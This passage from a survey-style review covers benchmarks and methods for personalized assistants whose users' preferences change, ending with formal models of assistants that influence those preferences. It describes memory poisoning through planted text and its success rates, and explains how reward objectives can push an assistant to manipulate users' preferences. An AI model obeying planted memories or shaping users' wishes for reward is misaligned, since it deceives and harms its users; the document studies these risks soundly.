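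| Test | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the old belief still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5% | 22% | 20% | 90% |
| Make a request that assumes it does | Plan maintenance for the bike he rides every day | 22% | 2% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Make a request that depends on the new situation | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 63% | 23% | 6% | 37.5% |
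| Overall | | 55.2% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory program, usually recognized that the old belief was out of date when asked directly, but often went along with a request that assumed the belief was still true. Models also did worse when the new statement and the old belief were about different things, as with the leg and the commute, than when both were about the same thing, as when two statements imply different home cities.

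LightMem was the best of five existing memory programs in the test. Its search returned the new evidence in 77.5 percent of cases for the first two kinds of test. But when that evidence first arrived, LightMem found old entries and marked only 3.3 percent of them as needing an update. Even when the search returned the new evidence, the model accepted the false assumption 99 percent of the time.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, settles the matter when new information comes in:

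1. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation from each new conversation.
2. It searches for old entries that these changes might affect, including entries on other subjects. A health problem, for example, leads it to check travel habits.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
4. When the user asks something, the assistant treats only the active entries as current.

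With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The improvement was largest for false assumptions and smallest for ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better without any memory program. CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of areas of life that the researchers wrote in advance. Since every scenario contains a real conflict, an assistant that doubted all its old memories would lose little on the first two tests. *PACMI* (2026) fixes this with a newer set of 100 cases that also include memories that are still valid and questions about what used to be true.

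STALE is mostly about facts and circumstances, and preferences and values are just one of the ten categories its scenarios start from. The cyclist with the broken leg may like cycling as much as ever, so an assistant should suspend the old entry rather than delete it. Some of the intended conclusions are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds that the dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

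### Changes that the user states

A memory program can fail even when users announce their changes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark in which ten simulated users add, revise and withdraw information over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,171 such operations per user, 37 percent of them updates or deletions.

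The scoring penalizes outdated information as well as missing information. For each question,

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

where P is the share of required current items that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated items that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of all items checked. Suppose a good answer has to include three current items and avoid one outdated one. An answer that includes all four gets 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Ordinary scoring, which only looks for the required items, would give it full marks.

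With histories covering a quarter, GPT-5.2 scored 53 out of 100 on recommendations, the task that depends most on current tastes. MemoBase, the best memory program on this task, fell from 69 with a week of history to 46 with a quarter. Uddin and colleagues also added up the scores for all three tasks, for a maximum of 300. On this scale, the average penalty for outdated information rose from 18 points over a week to 30 over a quarter for the memory programs. It fell from 33 to 18 for language models that read the history directly, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted into their input, so the models lost both old and current information.

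The researchers read 25 of the best memory program's wrong recommendations and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the program suggested a historical biography. All six memory programs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer model might handle the same memories better.

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes its user histories from 2,500 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots. Annotators verified what each conversation revealed about the user. This makes the starting profiles more realistic, but not the changes. GPT-5.2 wrote the later conversations in which the user's information changes, because the researchers needed to know the right update.

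GPT-5.2 also did best at updating the profile, with an F1 score of 0.78. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75 to 0.77. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that even the strongest models have hit a ceiling. But two human annotators agreed with each other only to an F1 of 0.84 on the same task, so if the two figures are comparable, the models are not far below the best score the task allows. The models received the existing memories and one new conversation, so they didn't have to find the change in months of history.

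AlpsBench also shows that adding a memory program can make an assistant more likely to confuse fiction with facts about the user. Some users had played fictional characters in earlier conversations, and the assistant had to keep the characters' details out of its advice to the users themselves. GPT-4.1 mini did this 26 percent of the time without a memory program and at most 22 percent of the time with one. Once a program has stored a detail as a fact about the user, the model is less likely to recognize that it came from role-play.

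### Preferences that are only added or refined

Some benchmarks leave established preferences in place, which helps show how much of the difficulty comes from change. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users who develop preferences through everyday tasks and make them more detailed over time. Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 88 percent of questions about one area of life, and people given the relevant conversations reached 98 percent. The model's score is far above those in HorizonBench, but the histories are much shorter, at about 34,000 tokens, and the researchers did not discard questions that models could answer without the histories.

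Picking an answer was much easier than writing one. MemOS, the highest-scoring memory program, picked the right answer to 81 percent of questions about one area and 73 percent of those that combined several, such as travel and food. When the assistant had to write its own reply, its first attempt satisfied a simulated user in 55 percent of cases involving one area and 31 percent of those involving several. Multiple-choice tests, including HorizonBench, may therefore overstate how well an assistant would do in conversation.

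Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. In RealPref, the benchmark from *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), models could sometimes find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. For example, if a user dislikes crowds, three options may involve crowds and one may not. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores fell much closer to chance.

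RealPref's 1,300 preferences never change, but the researchers expressed each original preference in four ways: as a direct statement, as a mention during other conversation, as a hint through tone or metaphor, and through experiences spread over several conversations. Scores for written answers fell as preferences were expressed less directly and the history grew longer, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped these two models about as much as retrieval did. In the longest histories, of about 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best.

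PersonaMem (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, PersonaMem-v2, fall between these fixed preferences and the constant revisions in Memora. PersonaMem includes changes to a user's profile, but Uddin and colleagues count at most three updates or deletions behind any one question, compared with up to 94 in Memora. PersonaMem-v2 focuses on preferences that users reveal indirectly. According to Li and colleagues, it also found lower accuracy for changing preferences than for fixed ones, but neither benchmark records whether a wrong answer came from the old preference. A model that forgot the preference would therefore get the same score as one that remembered only its first version.

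### Where the results agree, and where wording matters

Across these benchmarks, models often fail to act on evidence they have. GPT-6 Astra missed changes even when given only the relevant conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted assumptions that it could reject when asked directly. Better recall alone won't fix this. The memory programs in Memora were clearly better than plain language models at recalling facts, but on average slightly worse at recommending things that suited the user's current tastes.

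Retrieval works in RealPref because the history contains remarks about the same subject as the request, but it fails in HorizonBench because the crucial conversation is about something else. If a user has said "I've gone off long explanations", a search for old remarks about explanations may well find the change, but it will probably find the old preference if the user has mentioned only a new job.

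Clearer wording helps much more when it describes the change itself. Li and colleagues rewrote the o3 histories so that users expressed their preferences either very plainly or only in passing, but kept the changes the same. Average accuracy was 27.9 percent with the plain version and 26.4 percent with the indirect one, whereas GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points from one sentence about the change. Repetition didn't reliably help either. When the new preference appeared more often in the history than the old one, accuracy was lower for two of the three question writers and slightly higher for the third. Stating a preference plainly doesn't show that it has replaced another one, since both could be current in different situations.

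The tests provide much less evidence about overreaction. The unchanged preferences in HorizonBench would expose an assistant that treated every event as a reason to switch, but they don't show how it handles a bad mood or a one-off request. To measure overreaction properly, a benchmark would need many events after which the user's preferences stay the same. At HorizonBench's 15 percent rate of change, 85 percent of events would be of this kind. None of these benchmarks measures style drift, because they test what users want and not whether an assistant can follow a change in how users write.

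## Adaptation methods tried on recorded histories and with user feedback

Researchers can test how well a method follows style drift by replaying archives of real people's writing. They sort one person's texts by date and give the method only the earlier ones. The method then writes the next text from a short description of its content, and the researchers compare the result with what the person actually wrote. By repeating this as the history grows, they can cover years of writing without recruiting anyone. Replay doesn't suit methods that need a user's answers or corrections, since an archive can't supply them, so researchers have mostly tried those methods on simulated users.

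### SPRInG: an adapter trained on selected texts

Kim and Kim's method, SPRInG, combines an adapter with a small store of old texts. They tried it on 100 researchers' abstracts and 100 shoppers' reviews, from the archives in which they had measured drift. The first of the five periods is the starting history. In each later period, the method learns from the earliest 90 percent of the person's texts and then has to write the last 10 percent. It works as follows:

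1. It scores each new text for how far it departs from what the adapter has learned.
2. It continues training the adapter on the 30 percent of texts with the highest scores.
3. It scores these texts again with the updated adapter, along with those already in the store, and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Kim and Kim call this store a replay buffer, although the adapter never trains on it again.
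4. When a request comes in, it searches the store for the two most similar texts and drops any that fall below a similarity threshold.
5. It predicts each next word twice, once from the request alone and once with the retrieved texts in the prompt, and averages the two sets of probabilities. If no text passed the threshold, it uses only the first prediction.

The score in step 1 is

S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + α log p_base

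where p_base is the probability that the main model gives the text and p_adapted is the probability with the user's adapter. Both logarithms are averages per word or part of a word. The first term is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the main model does, which suggests that the user has moved away from the adapter's picture. The second is low when even the main model finds the text very improbable, as it would with garbled text.

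Suppose Ruth's adapter dates from her years at the insurer. With invented log-likelihoods, three new texts would get these scores:

| New text | Main model | With adapter | S at α = 0 | S at α = 0.2 | S at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long e-mail in her old style | −2.5 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Short e-mail in her new style | −2.5 | −2.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Gibberish | −6.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −5.5 |

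At α = 0.2, for example, the old-style e-mail gets −(−1.8 + 2.5) + 0.2 × (−2.5) = −1.2. Without the second term, the gibberish would rank first. Kim and Kim set α to 1, which puts the gibberish well below both e-mails.

The score ranks texts but doesn't show whether Ruth's style has changed. The adapter trains on the top 30 percent even in a year when her style stays the same. In her first months at the haulage firm, when nearly every e-mail is in the new style, it still leaves out 70 percent of them.

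### Where SPRInG's gains come from

Kim and Kim measure success with ROUGE, which counts the words that a generated text shares with the real one. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-L the longest series of shared words in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Both run from 0 to 1. These are averages over the four periods:

| Method | Abstracts: ROUGE-1 | Abstracts: ROUGE-L | Reviews: ROUGE-1 | Reviews: ROUGE-L |
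|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model without personalization | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
| CAMA, a rival that trains on texts the model is confident about | 0.337 | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.125 |
| SPRInG's adapter only | 0.324 | 0.155 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Adapter and mixing, no threshold | 0.351 | 0.191 | 0.319 | 0.143 |
| Full SPRInG | 0.350 | 0.190 | 0.326 | 0.142 |

The full method beats CAMA by a statistically significant margin on all four measures. Mixing in the retrieved texts produces the largest gain. The similarity threshold helps only with reviews, where the search often returns reviews of unrelated products. Simply pasting retrieved reviews into the prompt gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.276, which is worse than no personalization.

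Selecting texts for training also helps, but probably not because the selection score detects drift. For abstracts, an adapter trained on every new text scored 0.300 on ROUGE-1, no better than the main model. Training on a random 30 percent of the texts raised this to 0.312, and training on the 30 percent with the highest selection scores raised it to 0.324, so half the improvement came from using fewer texts. Kim and Kim also tried setting α to infinity, which ignores the adapter and selects the texts most predictable to the main model. This can't detect a departure from the user's old style, yet it scored 0.323. For reviews, the choice of texts made almost no difference.

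It is also unclear why mixing the predictions works so well. For abstracts, ROUGE-L is about 0.155 with either set of predictions alone, but 0.187 when the predictions made with retrieved texts get a tenth of the weight. Averaging two predictions often improves a model's output, whatever the second one is based on. Mixing in predictions made with another person's texts would show how much of the gain comes from using this user's texts.

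Results from the simpler methods suggest that little in these histories has gone out of date, at least in ways ROUGE can measure. Retrieving only from the current period scored 0.301 for abstracts, compared with 0.299 for retrieving from the whole history. An adapter trained on the whole history did get worse over the four periods, from 0.319 to 0.282, while one trained only on the current period stayed near 0.32. Old texts may have caused this decline, but the adapter may also have overfitted as its training data grew.

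To simulate a sudden change, Kim and Kim replaced two periods of a researcher's history with somebody else's, then switched back. ROUGE-1 was at most 0.007 lower than with the original history. The method had already learned from 90 percent of each period, so this is a good result for an assistant that can retrain before anyone judges it. But the test doesn't measure the errors Ruth would notice in the first week.

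### What word overlap misses

ROUGE is a poor measure of style. Suppose Ruth wrote "Thursday is out. Friday?" The draft "Not Thursday. Try Friday?" shares two of its four words with hers and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.50. The draft "Regrettably Thursday is out of the question. Would Friday be convenient?" contains all four of her words and gets 0.53, even though she stopped writing e-mails like that in March.

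Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, found a real case of this on the same benchmark, LongLaMP. Their method has a language model describe 28 aspects of a user's style from four old texts, then write a draft and revise it twice to fit the description. When GPT-5.4 nano wrote reviews this way, its METEOR score, another measure of word overlap, was 36 percent higher than with ordinary retrieval. But a language model acting as judge rated the style less faithful to the user's, at 2.18 out of 5 rather than 2.34. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the style ratings improved.

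Kim and Kim also used GPT-4o mini as a judge for a fifth of the users. SPRInG scored 56 percent against CAMA on abstracts and 68 percent on reviews, where 50 percent would be a tie. These scores don't separate style from content, so it remains uncertain how well SPRInG follows a user's style.

Patel and colleagues' style descriptions can overgeneralize from a few texts, a weakness that an assistant's notes would share. Given four impersonal abstracts by one researcher, the model wrote that the researcher avoids the first person, but the researcher's next abstract used "we propose" and "we derive". An assistant would be wrong to treat this as drift, because four texts are too few to show what someone never does. The descriptions also lost information, and drafts written from the description alone, without the old texts, scored worse in all 27 comparisons.

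### How much model writing varies over the years

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines whether models' writing changes over time, as people's can. Cao, Go and colleagues collected 6,086 texts that 412 researchers, Reddit users and journalists wrote between 2012 and 2024. For each text, three models wrote one of the same length on the same topic. In one condition the models wrote each text separately, and in another they received yearly summaries of their earlier writing. To measure change, Cao, Go and colleagues averaged each author's texts by year and added up the distances between consecutive years.

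| Measure | Authors who moved further than the matched model, separate texts | The same, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | 20–33% | 10–31% |
| Meaning | 75–85% | 77–86% |
| Tone, readability and signs of personality | 76–97% | 78–99% |

The models therefore varied their words more than people did, but their meaning and tone less. A classifier could tell human from model histories with 94 percent accuracy using only the irregularity of the third group of measures, compared with 75 percent for always guessing "model". Access to the summaries made hardly any difference.

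These results are weaker evidence about personalized assistants than they may seem. The summaries described the models' own earlier output, not the person's history. One version of the prompt included one or two human examples, but no model received a record of how an author had changed, so none could follow that change. The models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V1) were also old and mostly small.

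Another problem is that the measure relies on very little writing from each person. The 100 researchers contributed 500 abstracts over five years, or one a year each, and the Reddit users contributed about two posts a year. For the researchers, the distance between two years is just the distance between two abstracts, which would be large for anyone who writes varied abstracts, even if their style never changed. Cao and colleagues have good evidence that these models wrote more uniformly than people, but not that the models failed to reproduce lasting change.

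More uniform emails could still mislead an assistant that learns from sent mail. If Ruth starts sending the assistant's drafts unedited, her sent mail will look more consistent than if she had written it herself.

### Asking first and learning from corrections

SPRInG infers a user's preferences entirely from finished texts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method that uses feedback from the user both before and after the assistant acts. PAHF keeps a memory of short notes for each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the assistant asks the user, records the answer and then acts. If the user then objects, the assistant either adds a note or rewrites the most similar existing one.

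In one example, the assistant asks Kate for her favourite drink and notes that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and it brings her a Coke without asking. She says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so it records the exception. On the third day it brings her tea, but by then she prefers coffee. The assistant has no reason to ask on the second or third day because its notes seem to cover her preference.

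Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated users in two settings. In one, an agent fetched and placed objects for 40 people in homes and offices. In the other, it chose products for 20 shoppers. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, first learned each user's preferences through practice. The researchers then changed the preferences and let it practise again. After each round they tested it on new tasks without any feedback:

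| What the agent could use | Objects: before the change | Objects: after | Shopping: before | Shopping: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's text gives 67.9 and 70.5 percent as results from *after* the change, but this would not affect the comparison much.)

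In the first setting, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than one with no memory. It had stopped asking because its notes left nothing unclear. In the shopping task, its score rose, but so did those of the other two agents with memory, perhaps because they were still learning the many product features when preferences changed. The first setting is therefore a cleaner test of adaptation.

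Asking the user questions helps mostly at the beginning. An agent that learns only from corrections has to make mistakes before it can learn. Adding questions reduced those early mistakes but improved the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points.

Liang and colleagues also give a bound on the number of mistakes. If preferences change K times over T requests, a share γ of requests is ambiguous, and the assistant asks k questions about each of these, with m equally informative answers to each question, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

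K + γT · m^(−k)

With 1,000 requests, 100 of them ambiguous, three changes, and one four-way question per ambiguous request, the result is 3 + 100/4 = 28, ignoring constant factors. A second question per ambiguous request would reduce this to about 9, but the user would have to answer 200 questions instead of 100.

The K in the bound assumes that one correction is enough after each change. This holds if Kate switches from tea to coffee, but Ruth's new job changes her greetings, sign-offs, e-mail length and perhaps how much she delegates, and she might have to correct each separately. The simulated users also report every mistake and say what they wanted. If Ruth just deletes all but one line of a draft, the assistant learns that the draft was too long for this e-mail, but not whether she wants shorter e-mails in general.

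An assistant could use both sources of evidence by asking a question right after such an edit, such as "Shorter from now on, or just for this agency?" The user can answer in a second, and the assistant learns whether the change is lasting and where it applies. PAHF doesn't do this because it asks only before acting.

### Real changes, passing remarks and planted text

Responding quickly to corrections is risky if some apparent corrections don't come from the user. Hossain and colleagues give another possible explanation for their example of the user who suddenly seems to want short summaries with no code. An attacker may have put the sentence in a document that the assistant read in order to change its behaviour, which is called memory poisoning. An assistant that trusts every new statement is easy to poison, but it has to trust some of them to keep up with its user.

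Some defences look only at where a statement came from and how long ago anything confirmed the preference it contradicts. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for all such rules. Let δ measure how different planted and genuine statements look in these two respects, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable), when the attacker imitates genuine ones as well as possible. Then, against the worst attacker,

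share of planted statements accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted statements must reject at least 60 percent of genuine changes. An assistant can do better by getting more evidence, either from more of the history or by asking the user.

Their system, CAPTURE, does both. For each new statement, a trained model chooses among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the statement aside, or ask the user. It asks when the probabilities of these actions are too evenly spread, with a threshold that allows about one question every twelve interactions. Statements set aside can't affect answers, and they expire after two weeks unless something confirms them.

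The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 artificial conversations by 96 synthetic users. This table compares it with simpler memories:

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly stored | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Replace whatever a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Accept only what arrives directly from the user | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
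| A standard model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE makes far fewer false updates than the memory that favours recent statements, and it follows nearly as many genuine changes. The standard model performs almost as well as CAPTURE, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training labels rather than CAPTURE's design. When an attacker could use CAPTURE's published weights to choose the wording, 24.7 percent of attacks succeeded, close to the 22.1 percent that succeeded against the rule that accepts only direct statements.

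When a user's preference differed between contexts, CAPTURE limited the old preference in 71 percent of cases, while the memory that replaces contradicted statements did so in only 4 percent.

CAPTURE can still lose such preferences over time. Without confirmation, its confidence in a preference that applies only in some contexts halves about every seven days, not counting a learned adjustment. For preferences classified as stable, halving takes 69 days. If the system had classified Ruth's audit style as context-dependent, it would have almost no weight left by the next audit.

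Hossain and colleagues also collected real histories from forty people, who used a neutral assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks and checked the preferences that software had extracted from their conversations. The researchers then inserted six attacks into each history and replayed it to every system. A judge compared each system's answers with those of an unpersonalized model, and preferred CAPTURE's answers 4.5 points more often than those of the memory that replaces contradicted statements. That lead was 5.4 points on the artificial conversations. Participants who rated pairs of outputs without knowing which system wrote them gave CAPTURE 4.1 and the other memory 3.8.

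The people in this study never used CAPTURE. During the replay, its questions were answered from stored labels, and the answers were always correct, whereas real users might misread a question, ignore it or get annoyed by it. Three weeks is also too short for many lasting changes, so the study is better evidence of how CAPTURE handles messy real conversations than of how it handles drift. On HorizonBench, which has drift but no attackers, CAPTURE was about as accurate at revising preferences as the memory that favours recent statements (0.78 versus 0.79).

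*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that can commit to a new preference, defer the decision, or ignore the evidence. It accepts a clear and lasting reversal at once but waits for confirmation of a tentative one. In a test with constructed conversations, CORE wrongly stored 11.6 percent of unsupported claims that conflicted with an established preference. The rate rose to 20.9 percent when someone put pressure on the assistant before it had learned what the user wanted, so a new user's profile is easier to corrupt.

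Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE's caution may delay adaptation when people express a real change only weakly. The delay could be long, because CORE keeps no separate record of deferred evidence. If Ruth gives one faint hint a week, each in a new conversation, the assistant might defer each one and never add them up. The changepoint methods described earlier avoid this problem by adding up weak evidence over time.

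### Memories that depend on other memories

One outdated fact can affect several notes. If Ruth's profile lists the insurer as her employer, it may also include notes that she needs the insurer's legal disclaimer and that her assistant chose a letter template for this reason. *PACMI* links such notes in a graph, so that new evidence against one also changes the status of those that depend on it. The system marks the outdated fact "superseded", a note it supported "needs verification", and a decision based on that note "historical only". It keeps the text of all three, so it can still answer questions about the past.

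On a test with 300 questions, PACMI made three errors and the best alternative made 29. All of the difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without its explicit check for these assumptions, PACMI made 50 errors on 100 such questions instead of three. Removing the step that passes doubts along the graph had a smaller effect, raising errors on the whole test from three to 11, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.057).

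The test also shows that overwriting old notes loses information about the past, which an assistant would need to return to Ruth's old style. A memory that rewrote old notes in place answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, while nearly all the others answered at least 95 percent.

The researchers supplied the links between notes by hand, and building them from ordinary conversations may be the hardest part. The new evidence affected every linked note in the test, so the results don't show how often PACMI would cast doubt on notes that are still correct. That risk is considerable for preferences. For example, Ruth may have liked numbered points long before the insurer hired her. "Needs verification" is a sensible status for such a note, provided the assistant then asks her or waits for more evidence instead of treating the note as false.

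### Comparing the methods

No study has run these systems on the same users, so their scores don't give a ranking. They do differ clearly in what they demand and what they put at risk:

| Method | What the user has to do | Extra cost | How soon it follows a change | Risk to preferences that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRInG | Nothing | 6 to 12 megabytes per user, regular training, and up to two predictions per word | After the next round of training | Training can weaken old habits, and only 50 texts remain in the store |
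| PAHF | Answer questions and correct mistakes | Extra model calls to read and write notes | After a correction | Rewriting a note can erase an exception |
| CAPTURE | Answer a question in up to one of twelve interactions | About 0.63 seconds per turn | After 3.4 turns on average in its test, against 2.8 for favouring recent statements | Preferences for rare situations fade |
| CORE | Clarify unclear remarks | About 0.02 seconds per turn | At once if the change is clear, later if tentative | Low, because it keeps the old preference when in doubt |
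| PACMI | Nothing | One model call per new fact and up to one per request | When new evidence arrives | It may cast doubt on notes that are still correct |

Only SPRInG learns how a person writes; the other four methods manage statements and facts, so they would miss Ruth's new style unless another program turned it into a note. An adapter or retrieved texts for style might suit Ruth best, combined with a memory system that keeps superseded notes and prompts her when an edit contradicts a note.

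The number of questions has to stay low. At 15 e-mails a day, CAPTURE's limit would allow more than one question every working day. Ruth might accept that in the week she changes jobs, but probably not for the next six years.

### The recorded user never reacts

In a replay, the person's next text is the same whatever the assistant produces. Ruth wrote "Thursday is out" in her real e-mail to the driver agency, and every draft is scored on how closely it matches that e-mail. If she had seen a good draft first, she might have sent it and been happier with it than with her own version, but every difference from her e-mail would still count as an error. Replay also can't show whether she would have corrected a bad draft, sent it anyway because she was busy, or stopped using the assistant.

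Replay is therefore a reasonable test of how well a method predicts what a person writes unaided, but a weaker test of whether the person would want the result.

PAHF's simulated users react to the agent only by answering and correcting it. Their preferences change when the researchers swap one set of instructions for another, and the agent cannot affect the new set. Neither kind of test would detect an assistant gradually getting its users used to long, formal e-mails.

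## Formal models of assistants that influence the preferences they serve

Researchers studying preference shaping need models in which the assistant's actions can change what the user wants. This work began with recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model to predict how users' preferences will change in response to a feed, so that a company could check a new system before releasing it. The model infers preferences from users' choices, using an assumed rule that links the two. The researchers define "safe shifts", such as the preferences users would develop with a random feed, and penalize a system for taking users far from these. In tests on simulated users, the penalized systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The predicted scores also tracked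 the true ones, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation. With real people, they could check only whether the model predicts behaviour, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

Someone still has to decide which preference shifts count as safe. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any general rule could determine this.

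### Preferences as part of the state

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. Training looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

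M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of mental conditions the user can be in, and each condition θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with the user in condition θ, leads to state s′ and condition θ′. When the assistant drafts an e-mail for Ruth, it may therefore change her preferences as well as her outbox.

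Any θ can score any step, including one that happens while the user has a different θ. Ruth can say today what she thinks of receiving long drafts next year, even if by then she would like them. An engineer could instead add θ to the state and keep a single reward function, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this either leaves the main question open or implicitly answers it by using the user's θ at each moment to score only that moment.

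In this framework, R_θ is whatever a good reward-learning method would infer from the user at that time. A change in θ can therefore reflect a passing mood or a new belief as well as preference drift.

Carroll and colleagues define an assistant as influencing its user if it changes the probability distribution over how the user's θ evolves, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the user. The definition covers side effects and doesn't require any intention to manipulate. However, it requires specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is hard for an assistant that someone uses all day.

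*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model but adds a separate variable for how the system presents information and asks for input. If Ruth starts to like long e-mails, the cause may be the drafts or a screen that makes "send" easier to press than "shorten". Separating the two would help a designer decide which to change.

### Ten days with a nudge

Suppose Ruth's assistant can write in her terse style or in a generic one. After one day of generic drafts, her taste changes for good. These invented numbers show how she would rate a day of each style:

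| | Terse style | Generic style |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 5 | 2 |
| Ruth after the nudge | 3 | 8 |

Ten days of terse drafts earn 50 points. Switching to the generic style earns 2 points on the first day and 8 on each of the other nine, for a total of 74. But by Ruth's current preferences, ten days of the generic style are worth only 20 points.

Suppose a developer trains the assistant to maximize the sum of ten daily ratings and assumes that Ruth's preferences are fixed. Training makes the nudge more likely because nudging her leads to a higher total. The rise from 2 to 8 looks to the developer like better drafts. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant has learned what Ruth likes or has changed her preferences to favor what it writes.

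Carroll and colleagues describe a case with more at stake. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her of them. She then ends up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

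Over a one-day horizon, the terse style earns 5 and the nudge earns 2, so the assistant keeps the terse style. Over h days, the terse style earns 5h and the nudge earns 8h − 6. The two are equal at two days, and the nudge earns more over any longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the user's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, maximizing the sum of daily rewards favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

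How long the nudge takes to produce a net gain depends on the numbers in the example. If Ruth rated the generic style at 5.1 instead of 8 after her preferences changed, the nudge would produce a net gain only from day 32.

A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can create other incentives. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Changing the horizon therefore can't remove every incentive to influence users.

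### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could pursue for a user whose preferences change. The table applies them to Ruth, with the terse style counted as inaction because she writes that way without help:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Best choice for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's self scores that day | Nudge (74 against 50) | Rewards influence that pays off later |
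| Final reward | The self at the end scores every day | Nudge (80 against 50) | Earlier selves have no say |
| Initial reward | The self at the start scores every day | Terse (50 against 20) | Holds users to old wishes and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the assistant | Terse (50 against 20) | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
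| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's self, but the assistant must leave the course of her preferences as it was | Terse | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Today's self scores today | Terse (5 against 2) | Allows clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has declared correct | Terse or generic, depending on the self | Somebody has to choose |
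| ParetoUD | Every possible self must find the result at least as good as inaction | Terse | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". In Ruth's case, every generic day loses her original self 3 points, so ParetoUD forbids them all. It would still allow the assistant to correct her typing errors, as long as both versions of Ruth want that.

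Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximize total clicks come close to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on human comparisons of replies, which is closer to final reward because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Learning a user's preferences once and then training on long simulated conversations would be similar to initial reward.

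Initial reward can cause harm even though an assistant gains nothing by changing preferences that it will never consult again. If a therapy chatbot learned what Charlie wanted while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Initial reward can also push people away from their original wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

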